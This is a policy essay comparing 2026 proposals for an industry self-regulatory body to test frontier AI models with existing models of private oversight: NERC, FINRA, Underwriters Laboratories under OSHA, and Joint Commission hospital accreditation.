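FERC can, however, order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter. In April 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. On March 7, 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC filed one in May, and FERC approved it in November and ordered changes to its wording. The process was quick once FERC acted, but the approval came 19 months after the attack.

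According to Thomas, FERC cannot impose any consequences if NERC's answer is inadequate. This is slightly too strong, because the statute lets FERC take action against NERC to enforce its orders, so NERC could not ignore one. A weak answer that arrives on time is harder to deal with than a refusal to answer. FERC can return it and ask again, but the grid has no adequate standard in the meantime.

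The SEC, by contrast, can rewrite FINRA's rules but seldom does. Thomas would combine the two powers. The AI supervisor could request a rule by a statutory deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response fell short. Public comment, written reasons and court review would restrain a supervisor that wanted to take over the drafting. This is a better threat than either precedent offers. But it works only if the supervisor could write a decent rule itself, and one reason for having an SRO was that government is short of people who can.

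### A model that crosses a biological-risk threshold

Thomas's example in April is a lab whose new model scores above a set threshold on the SRO's test of biological risk. Together with the enforcement process from July, the case would go like this:

1. The score obliges the lab to run a specified set of further safety tests and submit the results before release.
2. If the results are inadequate, the lab must add safeguards or the SRO blocks the release.
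3. A lab that disputes the finding enters a settlement process meant to fix the problem. If that fails, there is a formal decision, with appeals to the SRO's board, the supervisor and a federal court.
4. If the lab releases the model without finishing the process, the SRO can suspend it and impose fines.
5. If the SRO does nothing, the supervisor can go to court to have the model suspended.

Delay favors the public before a model's release, because the model stays off the market while the argument continues, but it favors the lab after release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece by Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, recommends that a federal agency review serious penalties before they take effect, partly for constitutional reasons. Under that rule, a dangerous model could stay on sale during the review unless the agency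 worked in days rather than months. If the lab had published the model's weights, a suspension would not recall copies already downloaded.

Most of the protection therefore comes from the first two steps, which depend on the right test and the right threshold. Thomas would let the SRO update benchmarks immediately and give the supervisor a period to suspend the change. That order seems right, since a dangerous model could pass an outdated test.

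### Google, Hassabis and Bessent

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) links to Thomas's April article and proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. Google accepts 10²⁶ operations as a first criterion for a frontier model but wants a capability test to replace it promptly.

At first the FARO would check procedure more than safety. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would assess once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Audits against common standards would come later. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to findings before the report became final, and only the FARO would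 receive the report. Google reasonably wants to keep trade secrets and security flaws confidential, but under these terms the public would not learn that a company had failed its audit.

Google's list of precedents is also rather loose. NERC comes first and FINRA is included, but so is the American Medical Association, which doctors do not have to join to practice.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants a body that examines the models themselves. Labs would at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the US market. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on security testing, and would eventually write its own secret tests so that labs could not train their models to pass them. It would update its evaluations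 perhaps every quarter.

Hassabis also goes further than the others by suggesting that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading labs. His reason is that "nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen". Thomas's argument about rivalry applies most strongly here, since a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind.

Much less detail is available about the government's own plan. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it. Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would have helped set the standards alongside the AI companies.

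| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or mandatory? | Mandatory, by statute | Membership follows from building a frontier model | Voluntary, then mandatory | Unclear, but close to the existing voluntary reviews |
| Who decides what counts as frontier? | The supervisor | NIST or the FARO | The body itself | Unclear |
| Who tests? | The body's staff | Developers, with outside auditors | The body, with agencies and national laboratories | Unclear |
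| Who supervises? | An agency built from CAISI | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | The federal government, agency not named | SEC |
| Who pays? | Computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |

The proposals differ most on testing. A developer could pass Google's first audits by following its own weak framework. Thomas and Hassabis would both have someone outside the company judge whether the model is safe enough to release, as the argument from irreversible harm requires. But Hassabis would make participation voluntary at first, so a lab under commercial pressure could initially opt out.

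### What became of the White House plan

The plan stalled over the summer. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported on August 27 that officials had circulated a draft order calling for an AI SRO. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described a White House still working out its policy and also considering a ban on Chinese open models. According to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly called Trump about the proposed regulator. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relayed The Information's account that the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government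 went further.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already in discussions, which *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces to Hassabis's July essay. By late September they planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027, this time without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The authority would set rules for pre-release tests and incident reports and decide which outside auditors are qualified, but the plan did not specify its enforcement powers. 李 wrote that the founders did not expect to include Meta and many open-weight developers in the first round of evaluations and had not settled how to divide testing with CAISI.

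The White House chose an industry pledge instead of a mandatory body. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a source, that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the September 29 accord at a state dinner the week before. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The December deadlines do not revive the regulator.

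In April Thomas called an SRO the most politically viable path, because the safety camp would get binding rules and the industry would help write them. The events of August count against that claim, since opposition from two chief executives was apparently enough to stop even a draft. In Thomas's view, an executive order would not have been enough anyway, because compulsory membership needs a statute. Until Congress passes one, Thomas thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary body with protection from antitrust suits.

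The labs' own authority could not compel developers to join, and it presumably would not have that protection. It would also leave Thomas's first problem unsolved, because a competitor that stayed out could still release sooner.

### An existing SRO moves first

The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE), a small US exchange for companies that commit to long-term goals, has taken a different approach. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), a press release dated December 1, announced proposals that would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them. Public reporting improves on Google's confidential audits.

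LTSE's *Regulation Resources* explains that the exchange is an SRO with authority over its member brokerages and listed companies. Its rules could therefore bind a frontier developer only if the developer listed its shares there. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were still private and weighing public offerings. Any developer that disliked the rule could list on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange instead, so the rule would mostly bind companies willing to comply anyway. As described, the rule also concerns a company's policies and safeguards and would not require a model to pass a test before release.

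The SEC still has to approve the proposals, but the filing shows that an SRO can propose AI rules to a federal supervisor without waiting for Congress. If the two big exchanges adopted the same standards, as both did with rules on independent directors in 2003, a listed developer would find them hard to avoid, though private and foreign developers could still avoid them.

### Would incumbents shut out their rivals?

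A body that the leading labs help run could write rules that keep others from catching up. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so compliance costs are not what keeps newcomers out. The supervisor could also strike down an anticompetitive rule, and would-be entrants and their investors could object during public comment.

This is a good reply to the worry about paperwork for now, but that may change. Bloomberg described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a rival to more expensive systems. If the SRO moved to a capability threshold, as Thomas wants, a company that had reached the frontier cheaply would have to join, and compliance would take a much larger share of its budget than of Google's.

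The reply also does not address rules that incumbents can follow easily but others cannot. Suppose the SRO required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. A company that runs its models on its own servers could comply easily, while an open-weight developer could not comply at all. The rule might be a good one, given the biological example. Members could vote for it because it makes people safer, because it removes a competitor, or for both reasons, and a supervisor reading the public comments would have trouble telling which.

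Thomas's July design handles this objection better than the April reply. It gives the supervisor control of the threshold and of the rules for open-weight models, so members do not decide who counts as a competitor or how to treat the developers they have most reason to exclude. Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner, also opposes letting members set the threshold, and would have any mandatory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Hassabis would let the body itself set the benchmarks, but would put open-source representatives on its board. FINRA reserves three of its ten industry seats for small firms, and an AI body could similarly reserve seats for its newest members. The objection applies most strongly to the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned in September, because the three founders would set the benchmarks and no supervisor could overrule them.

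## How Underwriters Laboratories and its rivals test products for US workplaces

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want their planned authority to decide which outside auditors are qualified to check AI developers. A government agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), makes a similar decision about the laboratories that test electrical equipment for US workplaces. It recognizes about 20 competing laboratories, and manufacturers choose among them. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best known and once had a privileged position.

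### From fire insurance to federal rules

In 1893 Boston's fire insurers sent an electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair in Chicago. Electric lighting was new, and insurers were paying for fires without knowing which equipment was likely to start them. Merrill persuaded insurers to fund a small laboratory, which opened in 1894 and took the name Underwriters Laboratories in 1901.

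Insurers who paid for both the tests and the fire damage had a strong reason to want accurate results. That incentive weakened when UL came to depend on fees from manufacturers. An insurance company still owns FM Approvals, one of UL's competitors.

At first no law required UL's mark, but manufacturers sought it because insurers wanted it, large retailers asked suppliers for it, and local inspectors accepted it as proof that equipment met the National Electrical Code, a model code that cities and states adopt. After OSHA opened in 1971, its early rules named UL and Factory Mutual, the insurance group behind FM Approvals, as examples of acceptable laboratories. A competitor could run the same tests but could not promise customers that OSHA would accept the results.

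MET Laboratories, a testing company in Baltimore, challenged this preference in court. In 1988 OSHA set up a procedure through which any qualified laboratory could become a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL), and it recognized the first one in 1989, according to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*. Eurofins' *NRTL Standards* claims that the first was MET, which Eurofins now owns.

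OSHA's *Current List of NRTLs* had 21 names in April 2026. OSHA announced that month that one of them, the German laboratory TÜV SÜD Product Services, had just given up its recognition. That left 20, not counting any OSHA has added since.

### How OSHA recognizes a laboratory

OSHA has no authority over manufacturers, so it requires employers to use approved versions of 39 types of product, including most electrical equipment, and can fine employers that do not. Manufacturers pay for certification because their customers need it. Congress could influence AI developers in a similar way by requiring banks or hospitals to use only certified models.

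The regulation *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* (eCFR) requires a laboratory to have suitable equipment and trained staff, inspect factories, control the use of its mark and handle complaints fairly. OSHA accepts product test standards from outside organizations that consult industry, users, consumers and government, rather than writing its own, and it decides which of those standards each laboratory may use.

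Recognition also covers only specific sites, and adding one can be slow. TÜV SÜD America, a sister company of the German laboratory, applied in October 2024 to add a site in Yonezawa, Japan. OSHA inspected the site in April 2025 and found some problems, which the company corrected. OSHA published a preliminary notice in April 2026 and received no comments. It published the final approval, *TÜV SÜD America, Inc* (2026), on June 11, almost 20 months after the application. AI evaluators could not wait that long for permission to use a new test.

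Laboratories pay the full cost of their own supervision. OSHA's *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2024) puts the cost of a new application and its inspection at about $44,500, and a routine audit at about $9,700. OSHA estimates that it carries out 48 audits a year, each covering only part of a laboratory's work, such as the accuracy of its test records. The fee calculation assumes 8,352 hours of direct staff time a year, or roughly four full-time employees. OSHA needs so few people because the laboratories do the product testing themselves.

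Recognition lasts five years. After the first renewal, a laboratory can renew by certifying that it still complies. OSHA can revoke recognition if a laboratory no longer meets the requirements, does its testing badly or misrepresents itself. The laboratory first gets a chance to correct the problem and may then ask for a hearing, at which OSHA has the burden of proof.

ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reported that OSHA had withdrawn its recognition of Applied Research Laboratories. A small laboratory, unlike FINRA, is easy to replace because manufacturers can go to another one. Removing UL would be much harder because so many products carry its mark.

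OSHA has applied its independence test more flexibly than the wording suggests. A laboratory must be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors whose products it tests, and of the employers who use them. OSHA first found that one laboratory, Curtis-Straus, failed this test, but then renewed its recognition (*Curtis-Straus LLC*, 2014). Since 2019, according to OSHA's *Directive Transition Memo*, the agency has mainly asked whether a laboratory can identify and control risks to its impartiality. This is probably more realistic for laboratories that belong to large international groups, but it leaves more to OSHA's judgment. Under both versions, the manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory, which is the most obvious risk to impartiality.

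### From a sample heater to a surprise visit

A manufacturer that wants to sell an electric heater for use in warehouses picks a laboratory that OSHA has recognized for the relevant standard and sends in a sample. If it chooses UL, UL's engineers test the heater and then write a detailed description of the construction they have approved, including the components.

Next, an engineer visits the factory to check that heaters from the production line match the sample. OSHA does not allow the manufacturer to ship certified products before this inspection, according to a policy quoted in its *Temporary Revision to Policy Impacting Factory Surveillance for Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2020). After the factory passes, the manufacturer can put UL's mark on every heater it makes that matches the sample.

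UL's guide *FUStart* (2017) tells manufacturers to expect at least four visits a year for most electrical appliances, normally without warning. For smoke alarms and other life-safety products, the number of visits depends on how many UL labels the factory uses. Under UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023), the factory must let UL's engineer in immediately at any time during working hours. The engineer picks heaters at random, compares them with the written description, and checks the factory's test records and the calibration of its instruments. Some samples go back to the laboratory.

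FM Approvals used to schedule its audits with customers. FM Approvals' *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020) reports that an OSHA directive of October 2019 ended this practice for products under OSHA's program by requiring unannounced audits. In May 2020, OSHA allowed remote inspections because of the pandemic, an exception it withdrew in July 2023, according to its *NRTL Memos*.

If the engineer finds that the factory has switched to a cheaper thermostat, the manufacturer can fix the heaters, remove UL's mark from them or scrap them. It can also ask UL to evaluate the new thermostat, but it ships heaters at its own risk in the meantime. OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010) explains that the approval is also void if a repairer or user later modifies a heater.

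These rules are workable because a heater's design can stay the same for years. An AI developer that updates its model every few weeks would need either re-approval each time or a rule about which updates are too small to require it.

### Who owns the standards and the laboratory

For most of its history, UL was a single nonprofit that wrote safety standards and tested products against them for a fee, so its competitors had to test to standards written by a rival. In 2012, UL moved the testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. A separate nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, writes the standards.

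The split between UL's standards writing and its testing business is only partial, because the nonprofit controls UL Solutions through shares with extra votes. It also received the money from the 2024 share sale. A standard that requires more testing could therefore make the standards writer richer. Other recognized laboratories limit this conflict because they can also test to UL's standards and take some of the extra work. Outside shareholders now expect UL Solutions to grow, which adds to the pressure to keep clients.

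Separating the standards writer from the tester also doesn't stop manufacturers from capturing the standards. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join the association that publishes the National Electrical Code and vote at its annual meeting against a proposal to allow plastic pipe. The proposal lost 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* that this kind of lobbying was not immune from antitrust law, but the vote had already kept plastic pipe out of the edition under consideration. Rivals could outvote open-weight AI developers on a standard in much the same way.

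### Does outside testing make products safer?

In Europe, manufacturers of most ordinary electrical goods can declare their own products safe. The European Commission asked OSHA to accept such declarations. OSHA sought comments on the request in 2008 and rejected it in 2010. European governments back up the declarations by checking products already on sale, which OSHA could not easily do without authority over manufacturers.

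In the mid-2010s, IFIA, then the testing industry's international trade association, bought electrical appliances and tested them. It found dangerous faults in about 17% of those that manufacturers had certified themselves and in under 1% of those with an independent mark. IFIA's members sell independent marks, so they had an interest in the result. Manufacturers that pay for a mark may also be more careful to begin with, in which case testing explains only part of the difference. But the gap is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

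The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had no such interest when it tested Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products. At the time, manufacturers largely vouched for their own products. In 2010 GAO reported that it had submitted 20 fake products and obtained the label for 15, including an alarm clock that ran on gasoline. The program began to require independent certification the next year. GAO's test concerned energy use rather than safety, and it did not measure how often real manufacturers lie. It shows only that self-declaration fails to stop false claims when nobody checks them.

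There is less evidence on OSHA's own program. OSHA does not publish tabulations of the information it collects from laboratories, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether some are more lenient than others. OSHA treats all laboratories recognized for the same standard as equally capable. An AI certifier should have to publish its pass rates, and its supervisor should publish its audit findings.

A fake mark also protects nobody. For a 2018 report, GAO bought ten phone chargers with UL marks from third-party sellers on popular websites, and one was counterfeit. UL tested 400 counterfeit Apple chargers in 2016, and all but three failed basic safety tests. UL has a commercial reason to publicize such results, but they are plausible because counterfeiters probably have little reason to pay for good insulation. Counterfeiting should be a smaller problem for AI models that run on their developer's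 servers, because a customer could check the certificate with the certifier. It would be harder to prevent with downloaded models, which anyone can alter and pass on under the same name.

### Who pays when a certified product fails

Someone injured by a product will usually sue the manufacturer, which can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. UL's approval may help the manufacturer's defense but does not excuse it from liability. The laboratory is generally liable only if it was negligent, which is harder to prove.

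Courts have nevertheless allowed such claims. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss a negligence claim against UL by a man injured in the explosion of a fire extinguisher whose design UL had approved. In 1994 a California appeals court held that a plumbing officials' association, IAPMO, owed a duty of care to people who relied on its listing of defective plastic pipe. IAPMO's testing arm is now on OSHA's list.

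A laboratory would have trouble claiming the immunity that FINRA has, since OSHA describes recognition as "not a delegation or grant of government authority". The threat of a lawsuit gives laboratories an extra reason to be careful, which FINRA does not have. This incentive would be weaker for an AI certifier in the worst cases, because the damage could exceed the certifier's assets.

### What UL learned from burning hoverboards

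Hoverboards, the two-wheeled electric scooters, became a popular Christmas present in 2015, and many caught fire. Between December 1 and February 17, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household products, received reports of 52 fires in 24 states. By early February UL had published a set of electrical and battery tests for hoverboards. The commission then told manufacturers and sellers that their hoverboards had to pass these tests or could be seized or recalled.

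UL could move this quickly because engineers already knew how lithium batteries overheat and how to trigger the fault in a laboratory. Hoverboards of the same design would also behave in much the same way in the same test. The fires were frequent enough to show what had gone wrong and small enough for society to tolerate while learning from them.

Some AI failures are like this. A customer-service model that invents refund policies will do it often, and the company can test a correction. The catastrophic risks that Thomas wants an SRO to handle are different, because nobody can wait for 52 incidents before writing a test for biological weapons. Testers have to guess the failure in advance, and a model that passes may still fail in a way they did not think of.

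### UL's certificate for AI products

UL first set out its hoverboard tests in an "outline of investigation", a document it can use before a full consensus standard exists. Its AI certification is based on another outline, UL 3115, published on October 31, 2025. SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* describes UL 3115 as a framework for AI products that established standards do not yet cover. The assessment covers robustness, reliability, transparency, privacy, security and bias, among other things.

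UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March. One went to Qcells for software that helps data centers manage their energy supply, and the other to Omniconn for a system that monitors and controls buildings. Both products perform fairly well-defined tasks, so an assessor can ask what would happen if the software misread a sensor or an operator needed to take over.

UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* says the assessment covers a specific product for its intended use, and responsibility for design and operation stays with the client company. A frontier model has no single intended use. UL could certify a hospital's scheduling assistant built on such a model without finding out whether the model itself could help someone attack a power grid.

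UL Solutions also sells AI safety advice and training. Unless UL keeps the two services apart, a company could pay it for help preparing and then pay it again to judge the result. An AI supervisor that wanted to police this could reasonably start from OSHA's rules on impartiality.

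## How the Joint Commission accredits hospitals for Medicare

OSHA lets manufacturers choose among private laboratories, but it will not test a heater itself. Hospitals can either pay a private accreditor such as the Joint Commission or ask their state government for a free inspection. Both routes lead to the same Medicare approval, so researchers can compare private inspectors with public ones.

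### How the Commission lost its special status

The American Medical Association, the American Hospital Association and other professional bodies founded the Joint Commission in 1951 to inspect hospitals that volunteered. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, the government had about a year to decide which of several thousand hospitals were fit to take part, and many states had few inspectors. Congress therefore gave hospitals that the Commission accredited "deemed status", meaning they were treated as meeting Medicare's requirements. This also helped politically, because doctors and hospitals ran the Commission, and many doctors had opposed Medicare as government control of medicine.

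The 1965 law barred the government from setting hospital safety standards higher than the Commission's. Congress repealed that limit in 1972 and allowed the government to re-inspect accredited hospitals. But the Commission's authority still came directly from the statute, so the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, could not take it away. In *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), GAO asked Congress to change this. Congress ended the special status in 2008, and since 2010 the Commission has had to apply to CMS for approval like other accreditors.

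CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a rule published in June, describes how the agency approves accreditors. An accreditor shows how its standards match Medicare's and submits its inspection methods, staff qualifications and finances. CMS invites public comment and has 210 days to decide. Approval lasts up to six years. If an accreditor performs badly, CMS can put it under review and eventually withdraw approval.

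CMS (2026) has approved nine accreditors, but several specialize in places such as surgery centers or dialysis clinics. The Joint Commission competes with DNV, the Accreditation Commission for Health Care (ACHC) and the Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality to accredit general hospitals. In a 2018 BMJ study, Miranda Lam and colleagues counted 3,337 privately accredited hospitals, of which the Commission had accredited 2,847, or 85%. Its share has probably fallen since, because DNV has been winning hospitals from it.

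The Joint Commission is easier to replace than FINRA in theory, because it has rivals. But replacing it would require three much smaller accreditors and the state agencies to take on more than 2,000 hospitals.

### The public alternative

About a quarter of the 4,400 hospitals in Lam's study relied on state inspection, and many of these were small and rural. The main drawback of state inspection is that governments limit how often they do it. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) says states typically inspect a facility every three to five years, depending on their budgets, while accreditors must return within three years. Some hospitals also pay for accreditation because insurers value it or because they want the accreditor's advice.

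The state option also helps CMS supervise the accreditors. State agencies employ professional hospital inspectors, and CMS can send them to check an accreditor's work. They also investigate complaints at accredited hospitals. If they find a serious violation, CMS can remove the hospital's deemed status and put the hospital under state oversight until it complies. An AI supervisor that left all testing to private certifiers would have no such inspectors to check the certifiers' work.

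### What happens during an inspection

The Joint Commission usually sends a team that includes a doctor, a nurse and a specialist in building safety. Over several days, the team follows individual patients' care from one department to the next, talks to staff and reads records. They might check whether a surgical patient's allergy appears on the operating room's chart, and whether the fire doors on the patient's ward close.

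The visit is supposed to be a surprise because CMS does not want hospitals to call in extra staff, clear their corridors or tidy up their records beforehand. But CMS found that some accreditors gave up to an hour's notice, let hospitals choose "blackout" dates, or came in the same month of every cycle. Some facilities could guess the date because the accreditor had just contacted them about a payment.

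The new rule bans advance notice of inspections from June 2027. Hospitals objected that impostors with fake credentials had tried to get in, and that notice let staff confirm who was coming. CMS replied that no state-inspected facility had reported this problem, even though state inspectors also arrive unannounced, and that hospitals can check credentials at the door. That answer seems sufficient. One commenter asked for 24 hours' notice, arguing that nobody could change the outcome in a day, but a day is enough time to add nurses to a shift.

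After the visit, the hospital receives a list of findings. Medicare's rules distinguish three levels of seriousness:

- A standard-level deficiency breaks part of a requirement without seriously limiting care.
- A condition-level deficiency substantially limits the hospital's ability to give adequate care, or endangers patients' health or safety.
- Immediate jeopardy is a condition-level deficiency that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury or death.

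The hospital normally has 60 days to show the Commission that it has corrected its problems. For a condition-level deficiency, inspectors also return to check the corrections. The Commission can then accredit the hospital, accredit it subject to another visit, or deny accreditation. Most hospitals with problems therefore fix them and keep their accreditation.

Patients cannot read most of the Commission's inspection reports. Its website shows whether a hospital is accredited, but federal law generally prevents CMS from releasing an accreditor's inspection report unless the report relates to enforcement. In 2017 CMS proposed that accreditors publish the reports themselves, then dropped the idea because of that law. State inspection reports are public, so a hospital that pays an accreditor to inspect it gets more privacy than one inspected by the state. Congress could easily avoid repeating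 this difference in an AI statute.

### How often accreditors miss serious problems

To test accreditors, CMS used to send state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. These validation surveys covered the whole hospital, and the state team did not know what the accreditor had found. CMS then calculated a "disparity rate", the share of re-inspected hospitals where the state found a condition-level deficiency and the accreditor had cited nothing comparable. A deficiency counted only if it was reasonable to conclude that it had existed when the accreditor visited. An inspection counted as a miss if the accreditor had missed even one such deficiency.

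Suppose the state re-inspects 20 hospitals and finds serious problems at ten of them. The accreditor had cited comparable problems at four of the ten and missed at least one serious problem at each of the other six. The disparity rate is six out of 20, or 30%, but the accreditor missed a serious problem at 60% of the hospitals where the state found any.

For its 2004 report, GAO looked at 500 hospitals that states had re-inspected after a Joint Commission visit. The states found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Commission had missed them at 123 of those. That is about 25% of all the hospitals in the sample, but 78% of those with serious deficiencies.

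The latest rates for a full year are from fiscal year 2019:

| Type of facility | Facilities with deemed status | Re-inspected | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 3,332 | 99 | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 466 | 20 | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and mostly rural) | 449 | 13 | 46% |
| Surgery centers | 1,803 | 67 | 34% |
| Hospices | 2,458 | 32 | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 4,034 | 84 | 8% |

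These are averages across accreditors, and some of the samples are tiny. The hospital rate had been 47% the year before. CMS suspended validation surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so its 2025 report to Congress added only about five months of data.

Accreditors and hospitals say the rate is unfair because the two teams visit at different times. A hospital may have changed between visits, perhaps in response to the first inspection. The rate also doesn't count serious problems that the accreditor found and the state missed. And there is no baseline for how often two state teams would disagree with each other, as they presumably sometimes would.

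The lack of a baseline is a weakness, but timing probably explains only a small part of the 42%. Home health agencies had the same 60-day gap but a rate of only 8%. The difference is more likely due to hospitals having large buildings to inspect. Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress* noted that accreditors' failures were concentrated in the physical environment. A fire barrier found missing was almost certainly missing two months earlier too. Such failures are serious, but they are weaker evidence of whether a hospital's doctors and nurses give good care.

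### Watching the inspectors instead

In 2024, CMS proposed to keep re-inspecting hospitals and also send observers on accreditors' visits. The 2026 rule keeps only the observers. CMS concluded that observation is more accurate and spares hospitals a second full inspection.

It also replaces the old disparity rate with a "process disparity rate". If a team is supposed to examine 100 Medicare conditions across its inspections and observers see it examine only 75, the rate is 25%. An accreditor that performs too poorly must submit a correction plan, which CMS will publish.

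Observing an inspection can reveal faults in the inspectors' methods that re-inspecting the hospital cannot. In a pilot of 30 inspections in 2018 and 2019, observers saw some teams keep to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation, and some accept a hospital's claim of compliance without checking it. An accreditor can correct faults like these more easily than it can improve a bad score.

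The new measure is still a poor substitute for the old one. A team could examine all 100 conditions, misjudge ten of them and still get a perfect process disparity rate. Inspectors may also be more careful with an observer beside them. CMS says accreditors did not send their best teams to the pilot inspections, but the teams may still have behaved differently than usual, and the accreditors knew about the visits in advance. The new rule requires surprise visits, although CMS says it may have to be flexible because schedules are hard to coordinate.

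An AI supervisor should both watch certifiers test models and run its own retests, possibly on different models. Retesting should also be fairer for AI than for hospitals, because the supervisor can test the same version the certifier tested, while a hospital changes from week to week.

### Does accreditation help patients?

Lam and colleagues compared results for 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or older between 2014 and 2017. Each patient had one of 15 common medical conditions or one of six types of surgery. They adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

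| | Privately accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patient experience, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in medical deaths between accredited and state-inspected hospitals fell short of the study's threshold for statistical significance. Accredited hospitals had significantly fewer medical readmissions, but patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its private rivals.

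Hospitals choose their inspector, so the two groups may have differed in ways the study did not measure. The study also includes no uninspected hospitals, so it cannot show whether inspection itself saves lives. But if private accreditors were much worse than state inspectors at finding the problems that kill patients, one would expect a difference in deaths, and there is no sign of one. The high disparity rates may mostly reflect problems that seldom affect patient survival, such as fire hazards. The benefit of a fire safety rule that prevents one disaster in 20 years would not show up in Lam's data, and frontier AI rules mainly concern rare disasters.

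Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena tested whether inspections change how hospitals behave. Their 2017 study in JAMA Internal Medicine covered 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012. They compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of an unannounced inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Patients do not choose a hospital based on whether inspectors are there, so the two groups should be similar.

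Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 800 patients, and in major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points. Both results were only just statistically significant, and the study found no change in infections or other measures that might explain them. The most likely explanation is that staff take more care when they are being watched, which supports CMS's ban on advance notice. It is also a reason to doubt that CMS's observers will see how accreditors' inspectors normally work.

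Stephanie Armour's *Watchdog Awards Hospitals Seal of Approval Even After Problems Emerge* (Wall Street Journal, 2017) found about 350 hospitals that held Joint Commission accreditation in 2014 while violating Medicare requirements. More than a third of them had further violations in 2014 or the following two years, yet the Commission very rarely withdrew accreditation.

Many of these cases began with complaints to state agencies, so they cannot be used to estimate how common violations were among accredited hospitals. The article also did not show that state-inspected hospitals did better. It did show that accreditation is weak evidence that a hospital currently complies. The problem persisted after the article appeared. CMS (2026) reports that some facilities kept their accreditation even after the government had expelled them from Medicare over quality and safety. The new rule requires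 accreditors to withdraw accreditation in such cases.

### Selling advice to the hospitals they judge

Armour also pointed out that the Joint Commission has an affiliate that sells advice to hospitals, including help preparing for inspections. Other accreditors sell similar services, such as mock inspections. An accreditor might overlook a client's problems to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more. CMS opened an investigation after the article and asked for public comment in 2018. About half of the 128 respondents, mainly accreditors and hospitals that used the services, saw no conflict of interest.

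Accreditors say internal firewalls keep their inspectors from learning who has bought advice. One told CMS that GAO had reviewed its firewall and found no concerns. CMS decided firewalls are not enough, partly because the conflict of interest could affect the final accreditation decision even if the inspectors didn't know who had bought advice.

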